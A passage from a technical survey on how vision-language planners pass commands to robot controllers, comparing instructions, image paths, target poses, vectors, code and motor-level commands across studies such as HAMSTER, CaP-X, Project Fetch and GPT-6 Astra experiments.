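where $x_t$ and $y_t$ run from 0 to 1 across the image. An invented path for grabbing a cup might be (0.30, 0.20, open), (0.62, 0.48, open), (0.62, 0.48, closed), (0.62, 0.25, closed). A smaller controller, which also has depth measurements and joint readings, then carries out the movement.

Paths are attractive mainly because their training data is easy to collect. Software can trace a hand or gripper through an ordinary video, even if nobody recorded joint angles or motor commands. The HAMSTER planner learned from 770,000 examples of pointing to places in images, 320,000 simulated gripper paths and 110,000 paths from existing robot recordings. None of this data came from the place where the team tested the robot. Vision-language models without this fine-tuning were poor at drawing such paths.

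Each pixel corresponds to a line of points running away from the camera, so the path contains no depth. It also leaves out the gripper's orientation and force. Across seven kinds of unfamiliar conditions, Li and colleagues' system, HAMSTER, had an average success rate 20 percentage points higher than OpenVLA's. This was a 50% relative improvement, which implies success rates of about 60% for HAMSTER and 40% for OpenVLA. The path may not explain the whole gain, because HAMSTER's controller also had depth measurements.

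A target pose adds depth and orientation. *H-VLA* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Samsung model that predicts the gripper's pose and opening at the next important moment. A second network generates the movements that lead there. The team automatically selected the frame just after each time the gripper opened or closed, plus the last frame of the recording, as the important moments.

All parts of the model were trained together on about 183,000 robot recordings. In the first stage of training, errors in the target pose counted ten times as much as errors in the movements, and in the second stage they counted equally. The movement network received the correct target pose during training, but on the robot it receives a predicted one, which may be wrong in ways that did not occur in training.

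A pose doesn't determine the path the gripper takes to reach it or the force it applies on arrival. The automatic labels also miss events in which the gripper neither opens nor closes, such as the moment a sponge touches a table. Peng and colleagues list pushing, soft objects and delicate contact among the cases that need more work.

Like Meituan's model, theirs uses one kind of coordinate system for every robot, in this case centred on the camera. This seems to matter at least as much as having a target pose. The team removed parts of the model one after another and measured success on three sets of simulated tasks:

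| Version | Google robot, matched scenes | Google robot, varied scenes | WidowX robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without mixed pretraining and two-stage training | 85% | 81% | 74% |
| Also without camera coordinates | 68% | 59% | 68% |
| Also without the target pose | 56% | 60% | 54% |

### A vector with no words

The planner can also send the numbers that its network computes, without turning them into words or coordinates. In Helix, Figure's humanoid controller, a vision-language model passes a vector to a smaller, faster network that moves the robot. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a similar model from NVIDIA with 2.2 billion parameters. The vision-language part has 1.34 billion of them, and a second part generates movements by gradually removing noise.

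Passing a vector makes it easy to train the planner and controller together. A small change in the vector causes a small change in the movement, so the training program can calculate how the vector should have differed and adjust the planner to match. Words come from a fixed list and can't change by small amounts, which is one reason developers usually use labelled examples instead to train planners that output words.

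Such a vector can in principle carry details that are hard to put into words, such as the exact shape of a crumpled shirt. But people can't read or correct it. A planner from another developer can't produce it, so a company that wants to use a new general model has to retrain the planner and controller.

| Message | System | Where the planner's examples came from | New message | Left to the controller |
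|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | Hi Robot | labelled skills and invented requests | every second, or when someone speaks | grasp, path, speed, force |
| Short instruction | π0.5 | hand-labelled subtasks and spoken lessons | less often than movements | grasp, path, speed, force |
| Described motion | RT-H | labels calculated from robot positions | every step | exact direction, speed |
| Path on the image | HAMSTER | pointing data, simulation, robot recordings | once per task | depth, orientation, force |
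| Target pose | H-VLA | gripper openings and closings | with each chunk of up to 16 actions | path, force |
| Vector | Helix | joint training with the controller | 7–9 times a second | whatever training left out of the vector |

### When the message is out of date

Suppose the planner needs $L$ seconds to turn an image into a message, and a new message arrives every $T$ seconds. While the controller is using a message, the scene it describes is between $L$ and $L+T$ seconds old. If Helix's planner starts on a new message as soon as it has sent the last one, $L$ and $T$ are both about 0.125 seconds, so the scene is between 0.125 and 0.25 seconds old. A cup sliding at 20 cm a second moves 2.5 to 5 cm in that time. If $L$ and $T$ were both one second, the cup would move 20 to 40 cm.

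How quickly the planner's output goes out of date depends on its form. "Pick up the cup" is still correct after the cup has moved, because the controller can find the cup in newer images. A target pose is wrong as soon as the cup moves, and *Physical AI* notes that even a geometrically correct target can be outdated before the robot acts on it. HAMSTER's path comes from one image at the start, so the controller would have to depart from it to reach a cup that had since been moved. An instruction in words goes out of date when the robot needs to do something different, for instance when the gripper already holds the cup. Hi Robot's planner therefore runs again after one second, and immediately if a person says something like "leave it alone".

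The usual remedy is to give the fast controller its own view of the scene. *HiRT* (2024) describes a large vision-language model that sends a vector to a small policy. The policy has its own image encoder and runs at a higher rate, without waiting for the large model. On tasks with moving targets, this design raised the success rate from 48% to 75%.

Training can also prepare the controller for outdated messages. Figure trained Helix's fast network on vectors computed from slightly earlier images, with a gap that matched the planner's delay on the robot. RT-H answers two questions one after the other, which doubles its response time. As a related option, the model can be trained to predict the phrase for the next step, so that the phrase is ready when the robot gets there.

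A robot can instead stop and wait for each plan, but this wastes time. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapted π0.5 so that its language part writes up to seven waypoints. Each waypoint is a target position for the arm, a gripper state and the number of steps the movement should take. In LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for one arm, a waypoint has eight values, so writing seven waypoints one value at a time takes 56 runs of the large network, plus one to read the images and the request. On a real robot with two arms, a plan took 1.09 seconds to write and covered only about half a second of movement before the next request, so the arms were moving 29% of the time.

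The team then trained the network to output all the values of a waypoint at once. This reduced the maximum from 57 runs to 8, and planning time on the real robot to 0.125 seconds. The arms now moved 66% of the time. In simulation, the average success rate fell from 96.7% to 95.9%.

### Why a controller can ignore the plan

A fast and correct plan is useless if the controller doesn't follow it. Xie and colleagues' controller receives the images and the request as well as the waypoint. It learns by imitation, which in simplified form means minimizing

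$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert A - f(o, \ell, m)\rVert^2,$$

where $A$ is the recorded movement and $f$ the controller. Suppose that in the recordings the message always follows from the images and the request, so that $m = h(o, \ell)$. Now consider a second controller,

$$g(o, \ell) = f(o, \ell, h(o, \ell)),$$

which makes no use of the message. It has exactly the same training error, so the objective gives no reason to prefer the controller that uses the plan.

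The two controllers behave differently only when the planner sends a message that would be unexpected given the recordings. For example, if every recorded robot that saw a cup beside a jar picked up the cup, the second controller would pick up the cup even when the plan called for moving the jar. A planner is most useful in these cases. Real recordings are less predictable, since two people may do the same task differently, but the message may still add too little information for the controller to learn to use it much.

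π0.5 and Hi Robot are less exposed to this problem because their controllers don't receive the original request. They can still guess the task from the images. Puthumanaillam and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty with ARC.

Xie and colleagues tested whether the controller used the target position in a waypoint by replacing it with the arm's current position, which amounts to an instruction to stay put, and keeping everything else the same. The controller starts from random noise, so its movements vary slightly even with identical inputs, and the team used that variation as a baseline. Replacing the target changed the movements only 0.6% as much as drawing new noise did. Swapping the camera image changed them 281% as much, and swapping the request 158% as much. Lengthening the movement by four steps changed them 19% as much, so the controller did make some use of the waypoint's duration.

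They then ran 500 episodes of LIBERO's longest tasks with every target erased. The robot succeeded 91.0% of the time, the same as with the targets intact. The success rate alone would not have shown that the planner's positions had no effect.

The obvious repair is to feed the target into every layer of the controller, but this caused a different failure. The distance from the arm's current position $s$ to the target $q$ is roughly the sum of the movements the controller has to predict:

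$$q - s \approx \sum_{i=1}^{d} a_i.$$

If the arm has to travel 10 cm in ten steps, the controller can make a good guess of 1 cm per step without using any image. It learned to rely on this, so it followed the target closely but barely used the camera images to correct its course, and success fell to 15%.

The team kept the connection to every layer but restricted it in three ways. The target affects only the early, coarse part of generating a movement, so the final details have to come from the images. During training, the team also added random errors to the target so that the controller couldn't copy it exactly, and removed the target 15% of the time.

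| | Target as ordinary input | Target in every layer | With the three restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of erasing the target, relative to new noise | 0.6% | 348% | 42.6% |
| Response to a changed image, relative to the first column | 100% | 27% | 82% |
| Success with the plan | 91.0% | 15% | 96.2% |
| Success with targets erased | 91.0% | about 1% | 88.8% |

Across all four LIBERO sets, average success rose from 95.9% to 98.5%. The gain on the real robot, from 46 to 51 successes in 60 trials, could be due to chance. The team trained each version only once and used a single family of models, so the size of the improvement is also uncertain. Even the repaired controller completed nearly nine in ten tasks with no targets (last row of the table), because LIBERO's test tasks closely resemble its training tasks. A test in which the plan often departs from the recorded behaviour would better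 measure how faithfully the controller follows the plan.

### Training words and movements to match

Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, try to bring the two sides together by changing the planner. They first trained a scoring network to give matching descriptions and movements similar embeddings, taking the camera image into account. Then, for a robot that pushes blocks around a table, they did the following:

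1. Generate several pairs of a written subtask and a movement for the same request.
2. Score how well the words in each pair fit the movement.
3. Take the best and the worst pair.
4. Train the planner to prefer the words in the best pair, and repeat.

This needs no extra subtask labels, but it didn't improve the results. The average movement error was 0.163, compared with 0.164 for a planner trained only on human descriptions. The wording also matched the human descriptions less closely, with one measure of overlap falling from 0.41 to 0.30.

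A controller that received the correct subtasks had an error of 0.158, so even perfect instructions hardly helped. Either the controller made little use of the words or the test couldn't detect their effect. In every version, the directions of the predicted and recorded movements were almost unrelated, which suggests that the controller itself was weak. A more basic problem is that a planner can get a high score by describing what the controller would have done anyway. That makes the robot's account of itself more accurate, which was one of Wulff and colleagues' aims, but it doesn't give the planner more influence over the movement.

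In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that the labels in robot datasets are too vague to teach a controller to follow detailed commands. They change the controller so that it accepts whole tasks ("put the carrot in the pot"), subtasks ("reach for the carrot"), motions ("move left"), gripper paths, points in the image, and combinations of these.

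The examples came from an existing dataset. Other models found the objects and traced the gripper in each recording. Gemini 2.0 divided the recordings into subtasks and restated each subtask in every style. This turned 38,000 task labels into 206,000 subtasks and nearly two million commands. During training, a random choice from each frame's commands replaced the usual label.

This probably also makes the commands harder for the controller to ignore. "Put the carrot in the pot" applies to every frame of a recording, so it gives little information about the next movement. "Move left" applies to only some frames, so a controller that uses it will predict the movement better.

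### Whether words are a good place to divide the work

The comparisons in these studies support adding a step, expressed in words, between the request and the movement. When an expert chose Hi Robot's instructions, its controller worked almost flawlessly, so most failures came from the planner. Shi and colleagues also trained π0 on the same invented requests without a separate planner, and it did worse than Hi Robot, often clearing the whole table when asked to clear only part of it.

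Much of the benefit of subtasks in π0.5 came from training on them rather than from generating them at run time. Black and colleagues compared several sources of subtasks for the same controller. The full model did best, ahead of even an expert who chose the subtasks. The second-best version was trained to predict subtasks but acted directly on the request at run time. A version never trained on subtasks did significantly worse.

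General models without robot training made poor planners in both studies. GPT-4 came last in the π0.5 comparison. Hi Robot's planner chose suitable instructions over 40% more often than GPT-4o. GPT-4o lost track of the task once the robot started handling things, and once gave the command "pick up bermuda triangle". GPT-4 and GPT-4o each had a list of common commands to choose from. These results fit the view that a planner needs robot data, but the models are old and the lists gave them only one kind of command.

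Chen and colleagues varied the kind of command while keeping the controller the same. A person first acted as the planner, with at least two seconds between commands. With every style available, the robot succeeded at nearly all the tasks. When the person could use only one style, the results were lower but still better than with whole-task labels, and the best style depended on the task:

- Points and gripper paths worked best for objects missing from the training data, since the controller could reach for a position even if it didn't recognize the object's name.
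- Motions worked best for tasks about spatial relations, and were the best single style overall.
- Subtasks were reliable for familiar steps, such as reaching for a known object, but were never the best style.

Gemini 3.0 then served as the planner, without fine-tuning. It received the history of images and commands and chose both the next command and its style. It performed better this way than when it was restricted to subtasks. In one trial the robot mistook a toy mushroom for a hammer. A planner restricted to subtasks could notice the mistake, but it could only have the robot drop the mushroom and reach for the hammer again, which led to the same error. With motions available, the planner could send "move right and up to the hammer handle".

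None of these studies compares sentences, paths, poses and vectors while keeping the planner, controller and training data the same, so they don't show which form is best. Named steps such as "grab cup", which Huang and colleagues assumed in 2022 as the boundary between planner and controller, seem to work well for familiar actions and for tracking what remains to be done. A planner that can send only named steps has less control over unfamiliar objects and fewer ways to correct a controller that keeps making the same mistake.

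## How results change with the level of the commands

The clearest way to find where to divide the work is to change only the commands the model can send. Since 2025, several teams have done something close to this, with commands ranging from "find an apple" to setting the torque of a single motor.

### Programs that call perception and motion functions

*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) was an early example of having a language model, OpenAI's Codex, write a short program instead of a list of named steps. The prompt named the functions available on the robot, such as one that finds an object's position, and gave example instructions with matching Python code. It ended with a new instruction, written as a comment, and Codex continued with code. The software checked the code for a few forbidden operations and then ran it on the robot.

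For "put the cup left of the plate", a program in this style might be:

```python
target = get_pos("plate") + [-0.20, 0]
put_first_on_second("cup", target)
```

The first function uses an object detector, and the second is an existing pick-and-place skill. The model has chosen the objects, the direction and a distance of 20 cm, which leaves a gap of 3 cm between a plate 26 cm wide and a cup 8 cm wide. The skill does everything else. If the engineers supply only gripper movements, the program gets longer:

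```python
cup = get_pos("cup")
plate = get_pos("plate")
open_gripper()
move_gripper(cup.x, cup.y, cup.z + 0.15)
move_gripper(cup.x, cup.y, cup.z)
close_gripper()
move_gripper(cup.x, cup.y, cup.z + 0.15)
move_gripper(plate.x - 0.20, plate.y, cup.z + 0.15)
move_gripper(plate.x - 0.20, plate.y, cup.z)
open_gripper()
```

Now the model has also specified an approach from above, a grasp at the cup's centre and a 15 cm lift. The controller only has to calculate joint angles and follow a path. This program would work with a paper cup but fail with a mug wider than the gripper's opening, which a good pick-and-place skill would handle. The supplied functions therefore determine how much is left to the controller.

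A program can also respond to sensors without another call to the model. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a two-line loop moves a robot sideways until the detector finds an apple. The loop runs at the detector's speed, however slow the language model is. If a planner could only use named steps, someone would have to build a skill for this. The model could also turn vague words into numbers. Asked to do the movement again "but faster", the model raised the speed from 0.1 to 0.2.

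Programs can instead describe a good movement and leave the controller to find one. In VoxPoser, from 2023, the program builds a three-dimensional map with high values where the gripper should go and low values near things to avoid, and a motion planner looks for a path. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) reports that VoxPoser succeeded at 70–90% of real-world tasks but needed custom scene representations and prompts for each environment. In Language to Rewards, a Google project also from 2023, the model writes a reward function, for example one that increases as the cup gets closer to its target. An optimizer then searches for motor commands that earn a high reward.

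### Household steps and gripper coordinates

*EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 vision-language models on 1,128 tasks in four simulated settings. In two of them, the model picks household steps such as "find an apple" from a list. In the other two, it sends low-level commands. Navigation commands move or turn the agent by a set distance or angle, and arm commands set the gripper's pose and opening. To make the arm tasks easier, the team divided each position axis into 100 bins and gave the models detection boxes and estimated object positions.

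| Model | Household steps (ALFRED) | Household steps (Habitat) | Navigation commands | Arm commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 68% | 45% | 25% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 56% | 24% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 59% | 58% | 29% |
| GPT-4o without images | 58% | 56% | 17% | 16% |

GPT-4o did as well with navigation commands as with household steps, so low-level commands are not always harder, but moving an arm was much harder for every model. Images hardly affected GPT-4o's household scores, probably because it had a list of valid steps and received a text message whenever an action failed. With low-level commands, removing the images lowered its scores by 40 points in navigation and 13 in arm control.

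In a sample of GPT-4o's failures, misperceiving the scene caused 4% of those on the household tasks from ALFRED and 33% of those on the arm tasks. Another 44% of the arm failures were planning errors, which the team attributes to inaccurate gripper poses.

These scores are from models of 2024 and early 2025, and current models are far better at choosing gripper positions. The tasks also change along with the commands, a problem that newer models don't fix. Putting a book on a desk in ALFRED takes no grasping skill, so the table can't show how much of the difference in scores comes from the form of the command.

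### Taking away the ready-made functions

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, kept the tasks the same and changed the functions. Twelve models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, wrote programs for seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object from one arm to another. Each program had one attempt, with 100 trials per task at each of four levels:

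1. Functions that engineers had built for whole operations, with exact object positions from the simulator.
2. The same functions, with positions estimated from camera images.
3. Basic functions only, such as marking the pixels that match a phrase or solving inverse kinematics, with examples of how to use them.
4. The same basic functions with their written definitions and no examples.

The average success rate fell with each step down this list. Some of the low-level programs crashed, but that explains only part of the fall. Seven of the paper's authors wrote programs with the same functions, and theirs succeeded 88.5% of the time. No model matched that at the fourth level. The comparison favours the people, because they could run and debug their code before the test, while the models had to get it right the first time.

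Fu and colleagues then gave the models the printed output and any error messages after each program, and let them write another that continued from where the robot had ended up. This helped most models. Adding the camera image gave worse results than the text alone, but success rose when a separate vision-language model described in words what had changed in the scene. With those descriptions, Gemini 3 Pro did about as well with basic functions as with ready-made ones, and better than it had with ready-made functions and a single attempt.

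CaP-Agent0 is a fuller system built on this, and it needs no training. It adds a library of nine helper functions taken from the models' successful programs, and at each turn it merges up to nine candidate programs into one. Using only basic functions, it matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks. However, it had several attempts per trial while the human programs had one, and the helper functions came from successful runs on the same seven tasks.

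A better test of generality is LIBERO-PRO, which takes the LIBERO tasks and swaps the positions of objects or changes the instruction, such as from putting a moka pot on the stove to putting a frying pan there. Averaged over three sets of tasks, CaP-Agent0 succeeded 20% of the time with swapped positions, compared with 25% for the trained policy π0.5, and 16% of the time with changed instructions, compared with less than 1% for π0.5. CaP-Agent0's programs were better at following a new instruction, but most of them still failed.

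Training can also replace some of the engineers' help. Fu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve a 7-billion-parameter coding model, rewarding programs that completed a task in simulation. Its success rate at lifting a cube rose from 25% to 80% in simulation and from 24% to 84% on a real arm. Its success rate at stacking cubes on the real arm rose from 12% to 76%. The controller below the functions didn't change. The model learned only how to combine the functions, which were the same in simulation and on the real robot, so it had no camera images or joint movements to relearn.

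### From motor torques to a trained policy

Even the lowest level in CaP-X includes software for inverse kinematics. In July 2026, Berman and colleagues at Anthropic tested lower-level commands as well. They had a dozen models control several robots, mostly in simulation, using commands that ranged from motor torques to instructions for a trained policy.

The first tests used simple machines: a pendulum to balance, a one-legged hopper, and a game with pinball flippers, invented for the tests so that no model could have learned it from the web. A model could set the forces itself at every step, write a Python controller, or set up training for a new policy. Nearly all the models did worse at training a policy than at writing a controller, probably because training requires a suitable reward, network and schedule, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the result. GPT-5.4 was an exception in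 the flipper game, where it was the only model that consistently trained a competent policy.

The team then moved to a four-legged robot with 12 joints, a humanoid with 29 and an arm with seven.

| What the model produces | Robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Motor commands, step by step | four-legged | Claude Opus 4.6 kept it balanced but couldn't make it stand up |
| Motor commands, step by step | humanoid | no model made it stand up |
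| A Python controller that sends motor commands | four-legged | the best models balanced it for nearly two seconds |
| A Python controller that sends motor commands | humanoid | no model made it stand up |
| A reward, a network and a training schedule for a new policy | four-legged | GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview trained the best policies for standing up |
| A reward, a network and a training schedule for a new policy | humanoid | no model made it stand up |
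| Small gripper movements | arm | 0 to 5.5% of LIBERO tasks completed |
| Walking and turning speeds for a trained gait | four-legged | at best 54 points out of 100 on 11 navigation tasks |
| Changes to a VLA's proposed movements | arm | far above the models' own gripper movements, but below the VLA alone |

The simulator paused while a model chose motor commands for the legged robots, so these results are an upper limit. In real time, the models would have been far too slow. A Python controller avoids that problem because the model writes it beforehand, which is probably one reason it worked better. The team chose two seconds of balance because that was just long enough to show that the robot was stable. But when the robot could start on its back, Claude Opus 4.6 never got it to stand up.

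These results don't support a single best command level for every robot. A general model has some chance of controlling an arm's gripper directly, because the arm can wait for its next command. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models they tested couldn't control a humanoid without a pretrained policy.

A trained gait keeps the robot balanced, but the model still has to find the way. In the navigation tasks, the models mostly failed when they had to remember where the robot had been or plan a long route. Adding the robot's heading in degrees to each image helped every model. On a real four-legged robot, no model completed a loop of office corridors by vision alone. In another real trial, Grok 4.1 Fast located the target table in a reflection and sent the robot towards a glass door until someone stopped the robot.

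Claude Mythos Preview's success on ten LIBERO tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it could move a small cross on the gripper camera's image and read off the object and distance at that point. Its commands to the robot arm stayed the same, so much of the failure with low-level commands was due to poor information about distances.

The most surprising result came at the highest level, where a VLA called MolmoAct proposed each movement of the arm and the general model could accept, change or replace it. Every general model made MolmoAct worse at tasks it had been trained for. Claude Mythos Preview did more harm than Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 because it overrode good proposals too often. The team also made three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone. Claude Mythos Preview solved a significant share of these, while the other models solved few or none. A general model was useful as a supervisor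 only on tasks the policy hadn't been trained for, and only if it could recognize that the policy was out of its training. Each model had 36 trials on the new tasks, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

All these models came out before GPT-6 Astra. Scores also improved quickly from one generation to the next, though less consistently for motor commands than for high-level ones.

### Working out an unfamiliar robot's commands

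In these tests the researchers had already connected the model to the robot and described the robot's commands, which someone with a new robot has to do first. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), two teams of four employees, none of them robotics experts, had a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude.

The team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks that both teams completed. Its greatest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot's camera and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. There were several ways to connect, and the team without Claude abandoned the easiest one because of wrong information online and needed a hint from the organizers. Claude Opus 4.1, the model in that experiment, couldn't do the tasks alone and also got stuck on the connection.

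Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. For the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the times were:

| Who did the work | Total time |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes |
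| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, average of three runs | under 10 minutes |

A model can therefore do much of the engineering needed to connect a planner to an unfamiliar robot, at least if the robot has documentation and can already walk. None of the tasks involved controlling individual joints. Ilie and colleagues also say that Anthropic had not made a concerted effort to make its models better at robotics.

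The model still couldn't fetch the ball. Its program moved the robot behind the ball and pushed it, but without enough control to bring it back. People steering the robot by hand managed this after some practice, by watching how the ball rolled after each nudge and adjusting the next. The human teams' programs had also failed at this step, although a researcher with more robotics experience later wrote one that worked.

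### Measurements instead of ready-made actions

The improvement from the movable cross suggests giving a model better measurements and leaving the movements to it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robo-Harness K1*, tried this with a harness, which is the software that connects a general model to cameras, tools and a robot. The model chooses gripper movements, and before or after any of them it can ask for:

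- the regions of an image that match a phrase, each with a number
- the three-dimensional position of a pixel, or the distance from the gripper to an object
- up to three possible grasps, which the model must then carry out itself.

The harness also keeps track of measured points as the camera and objects move. To put a bowl on a plate, GPT-6 Astra located the bowl, inspected it through the wrist camera and closed the gripper. It then lifted the bowl 25 mm to check the grasp, measured the distance to the plate and made small corrections until the bowl was in place.

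Li and colleagues compared this with an interface that provided only colour images and the robot's state. They used the same 60 LIBERO-PRO cases for both models.

| Model | Colour images | With measuring tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16.7% | 71.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.3% | 93.3% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash, the weaker model, solved 43 cases with the tools, while Astra solved 38 without them. A difference of five cases could be due to chance, but without tools Gemini had solved only ten. In one of its failures, Gemini correctly identified the bowl and the plate, then moved the gripper back and forth across 14 cm in six commands while trying to centre it over the bowl. The tools helped both models most on tasks about spatial relations, where Gemini's success rate rose from 5% to 75% and Astra's from 45% to 90%.

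The harness also had different motion commands and a different way of storing earlier steps, so the measurements may not explain the whole gain. Removing one kind of tool at a time lowered Gemini's success on 30 cases from 70% to between 40% and 60%, which suggests the tools explain a good part of it. The simulator supplied exact distances, but the method also worked with ordinary depth cameras on a real arm, where Gemini completed eight of nine trials with the tools and one of nine without them. A person helped in one of the successful trials.

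Berman and colleagues found that overlaying a depth map on the image made almost no difference to an arm's success. A depth map provides the same kind of information as Li and colleagues' tools, but the model has to read distances from colours. The tools return a number for the point the model selects, as the movable cross did. General models seem to use a few relevant numbers much better than a full depth map.

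Some tasks still fail even with better measurements. With the tools, Gemini stacked and lifted cubes in every trial on three different simulated arms, but it passed an object from one arm to the other in only 5% of trials. In one LIBERO-PRO failure, the arm carried out only 26% and then 10% of the movement the model requested. The measurements correctly showed that the plate was 6.7 cm out of place, and the model kept sending small corrections until time ran out.

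The level of the commands also matters when a small model learns from robot data. Li and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5 in three ways on 107 successful episodes that Gemini had produced. They tested each version on familiar tasks with new starting positions.

| What the model learned to produce | Success |
|---|---|
| Measurement requests and gripper movements | 44.2% |
| Gripper movements as text, from colour images | 4.7% |
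| Continuous arm movements, from colour and depth images | 0% |

OpenVLA, which had already been trained on robot data, reached 30.2% after training on the same episodes. On tasks missing from the training data, the version with measuring tools succeeded in five of 36 trials, and every other model failed. A procedure such as "measure, move, measure again" may take fewer examples to learn than a mapping from images to movements. Before training, the same small model had failed every trial even with the tools, so domain data was still necessary for a model of this size.

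### Whether ready-made actions help a strong model

GPT-6 Astra can choose gripper movements well enough that ready-made actions might now hinder it. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) published a small comparison of this kind for Toloka, which sells training data. A real two-armed robot had to put an object in a container. The easier test had one object and one container, while the harder one had three objects and two containers, and the instruction specified which to use. Each test had 20 scenes.

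| What GPT-6 Astra did | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Chose among ready-made motions, from a text description | 25% | – |
| Wrote a program beforehand to detect objects and plan movements | 60% | 30% |
| Controlled the gripper from camera images | – | 90% |

Direct control on the harder test was far more successful than ready-made motions on the easier one. But the model using ready-made motions also received a description in words instead of images, so it may have failed because it couldn't tell exactly where things were. A fairer test of the ready-made motions would have let the model see the scene while choosing among them.

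The written program is a better comparison because it used the same cameras and the same underlying robot controller. It usually identified the right object but almost always failed on objects with unusual shapes, such as clamps, because its grasping rules didn't cover them. Under direct control, the model can look at the clamp and adjust. But direct control cost about five dollars per episode, and the robot's movements had to allow for the model's slow answers.

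Ready-made actions can reduce the number of tokens a strong model uses. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) compared direct control by Astra with control in which π0.5 carried out part of the movement. Across 50 simulated episodes, Astra used about 12.5 million tokens per episode with π0.5 and 22.6 million without it.

Whether an action helps or restricts a model depends mostly on which decisions it takes away from the model. A trained gait makes corrections many times a second, which no current language model can do, and still lets the model choose the direction. An action such as "pick up the clamp" determines the grasp, and a strong model with good images may choose a better one. This would explain why named skills did not improve Astra's results in the JustRUA experiments. The same kind of skill would probably have helped GPT-4o a great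 deal, because it was poor at choosing gripper poses.

Many systems from autumn 2026 use commands between these two levels. In *MotorMind* (2026), the model specifies a direction and distance to move, an angle to rotate or a gripper width, and the controller works out the motion and records what the robot actually did. *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026) describes similar commands, with the robot completing each movement and stopping before the model chooses the next. Commands at this level let the model handle an object that no skill was designed for.

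A developer could also offer skills and gripper movements together and let the model choose. The model would then have to judge when the skill is better, and the models that supervised MolmoAct often judged wrongly. On familiar tasks, they would have done better to accept every movement MolmoAct proposed.

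## General-purpose models that control robots with no added robot training

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work as the areas where the model leads, but doesn't list robotics. The following week Thijs Simonian, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, connected the model to a cheap arm with a set of paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams describes the results after five attempts as astonishingly good.

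Earlier general models could usually choose a sensible step but were poor at moving the arm to carry it out. In Anthropic's tests from July 2026, models that sent small gripper movements without extra measuring tools completed at most about 6% of a set of simulated tasks. Astra chose gripper positions well enough to briefly lead the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of VLAs such as π0.5.

Several newer models had overtaken it by late November. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) presents the Robot Intelligence Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one rating. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 second, ahead of every model built specifically for robots. A 400-point lead means 10 to 1 odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra has odds of about 100 to 1 of outscoring π0, the best system of October 2024. The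 odds of outscoring π0, for whichever model led at the time, doubled about every five months for two years, and about every five weeks from September.

Robot companies took this seriously. Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), an account of the Chinese industry's reaction, quotes Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, as saying that Astra had controlled a Unitree robot without any training by the company, finding paints on a palette and washing the brush. Wang also said that his biggest mistake had been not believing in AI enough. Shao's *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (2026) reports that OpenAI moved its robotics researchers onto other teams in November.

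### One control cycle

Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, connected GPT-6 Astra to simulated and real arms with little extra software. Their system works like this:

1. The software sends the model the instruction, the current camera images and the measured pose of each gripper. It can add the cameras' positions, distances or touch readings.
2. The model works out where things are and what to do next. In the main tests it also had to estimate the distance to any object it was about to touch.
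3. It returns a movement relative to the gripper's present pose. This consists of a shift $\Delta p$ in metres, a rotation $\Delta q$, a gripper opening between 0 and 1, and a limit on the number of controller steps.
4. The controller adds the movement to the measured starting pose:

$$p_{\text{goal}} = p_{\text{start}} + \Delta p, \qquad q_{\text{goal}} = \Delta q \otimes q_{\text{start}},$$

   where $\otimes$ combines two rotations. Inverse kinematics turns the result into joint movements. The controller rejects steps that would break a joint limit, but it can't guarantee that the arm will hit nothing.
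5. The arm moves at most 1 cm and about 3 degrees per controller step, then stops.
6. The software returns new images and the remaining distance to the target, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose the cup is 8 cm further forward than the gripper and 6 cm lower. The model returns a shift of (0.08, 0, −0.06), a straight line of 10 cm, so the arm needs ten controller steps, the default limit for one cycle. If the arm stops half a centimetre short because a finger has touched the handle, the feedback includes that error, and the model can compare it with the new image before closing the gripper.

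In a set of simulated tasks, an episode took an average of 23 cycles and 1.2 million tokens, or roughly 50,000 tokens per cycle. The total is high because the software adds every observation and result to the history, which the model rereads every cycle.

Many newer systems run the model as a coding agent, which writes and runs programs instead of returning one target at a time. The model still has to look at the result and decide whether to change the program.

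### Movements the model can't produce

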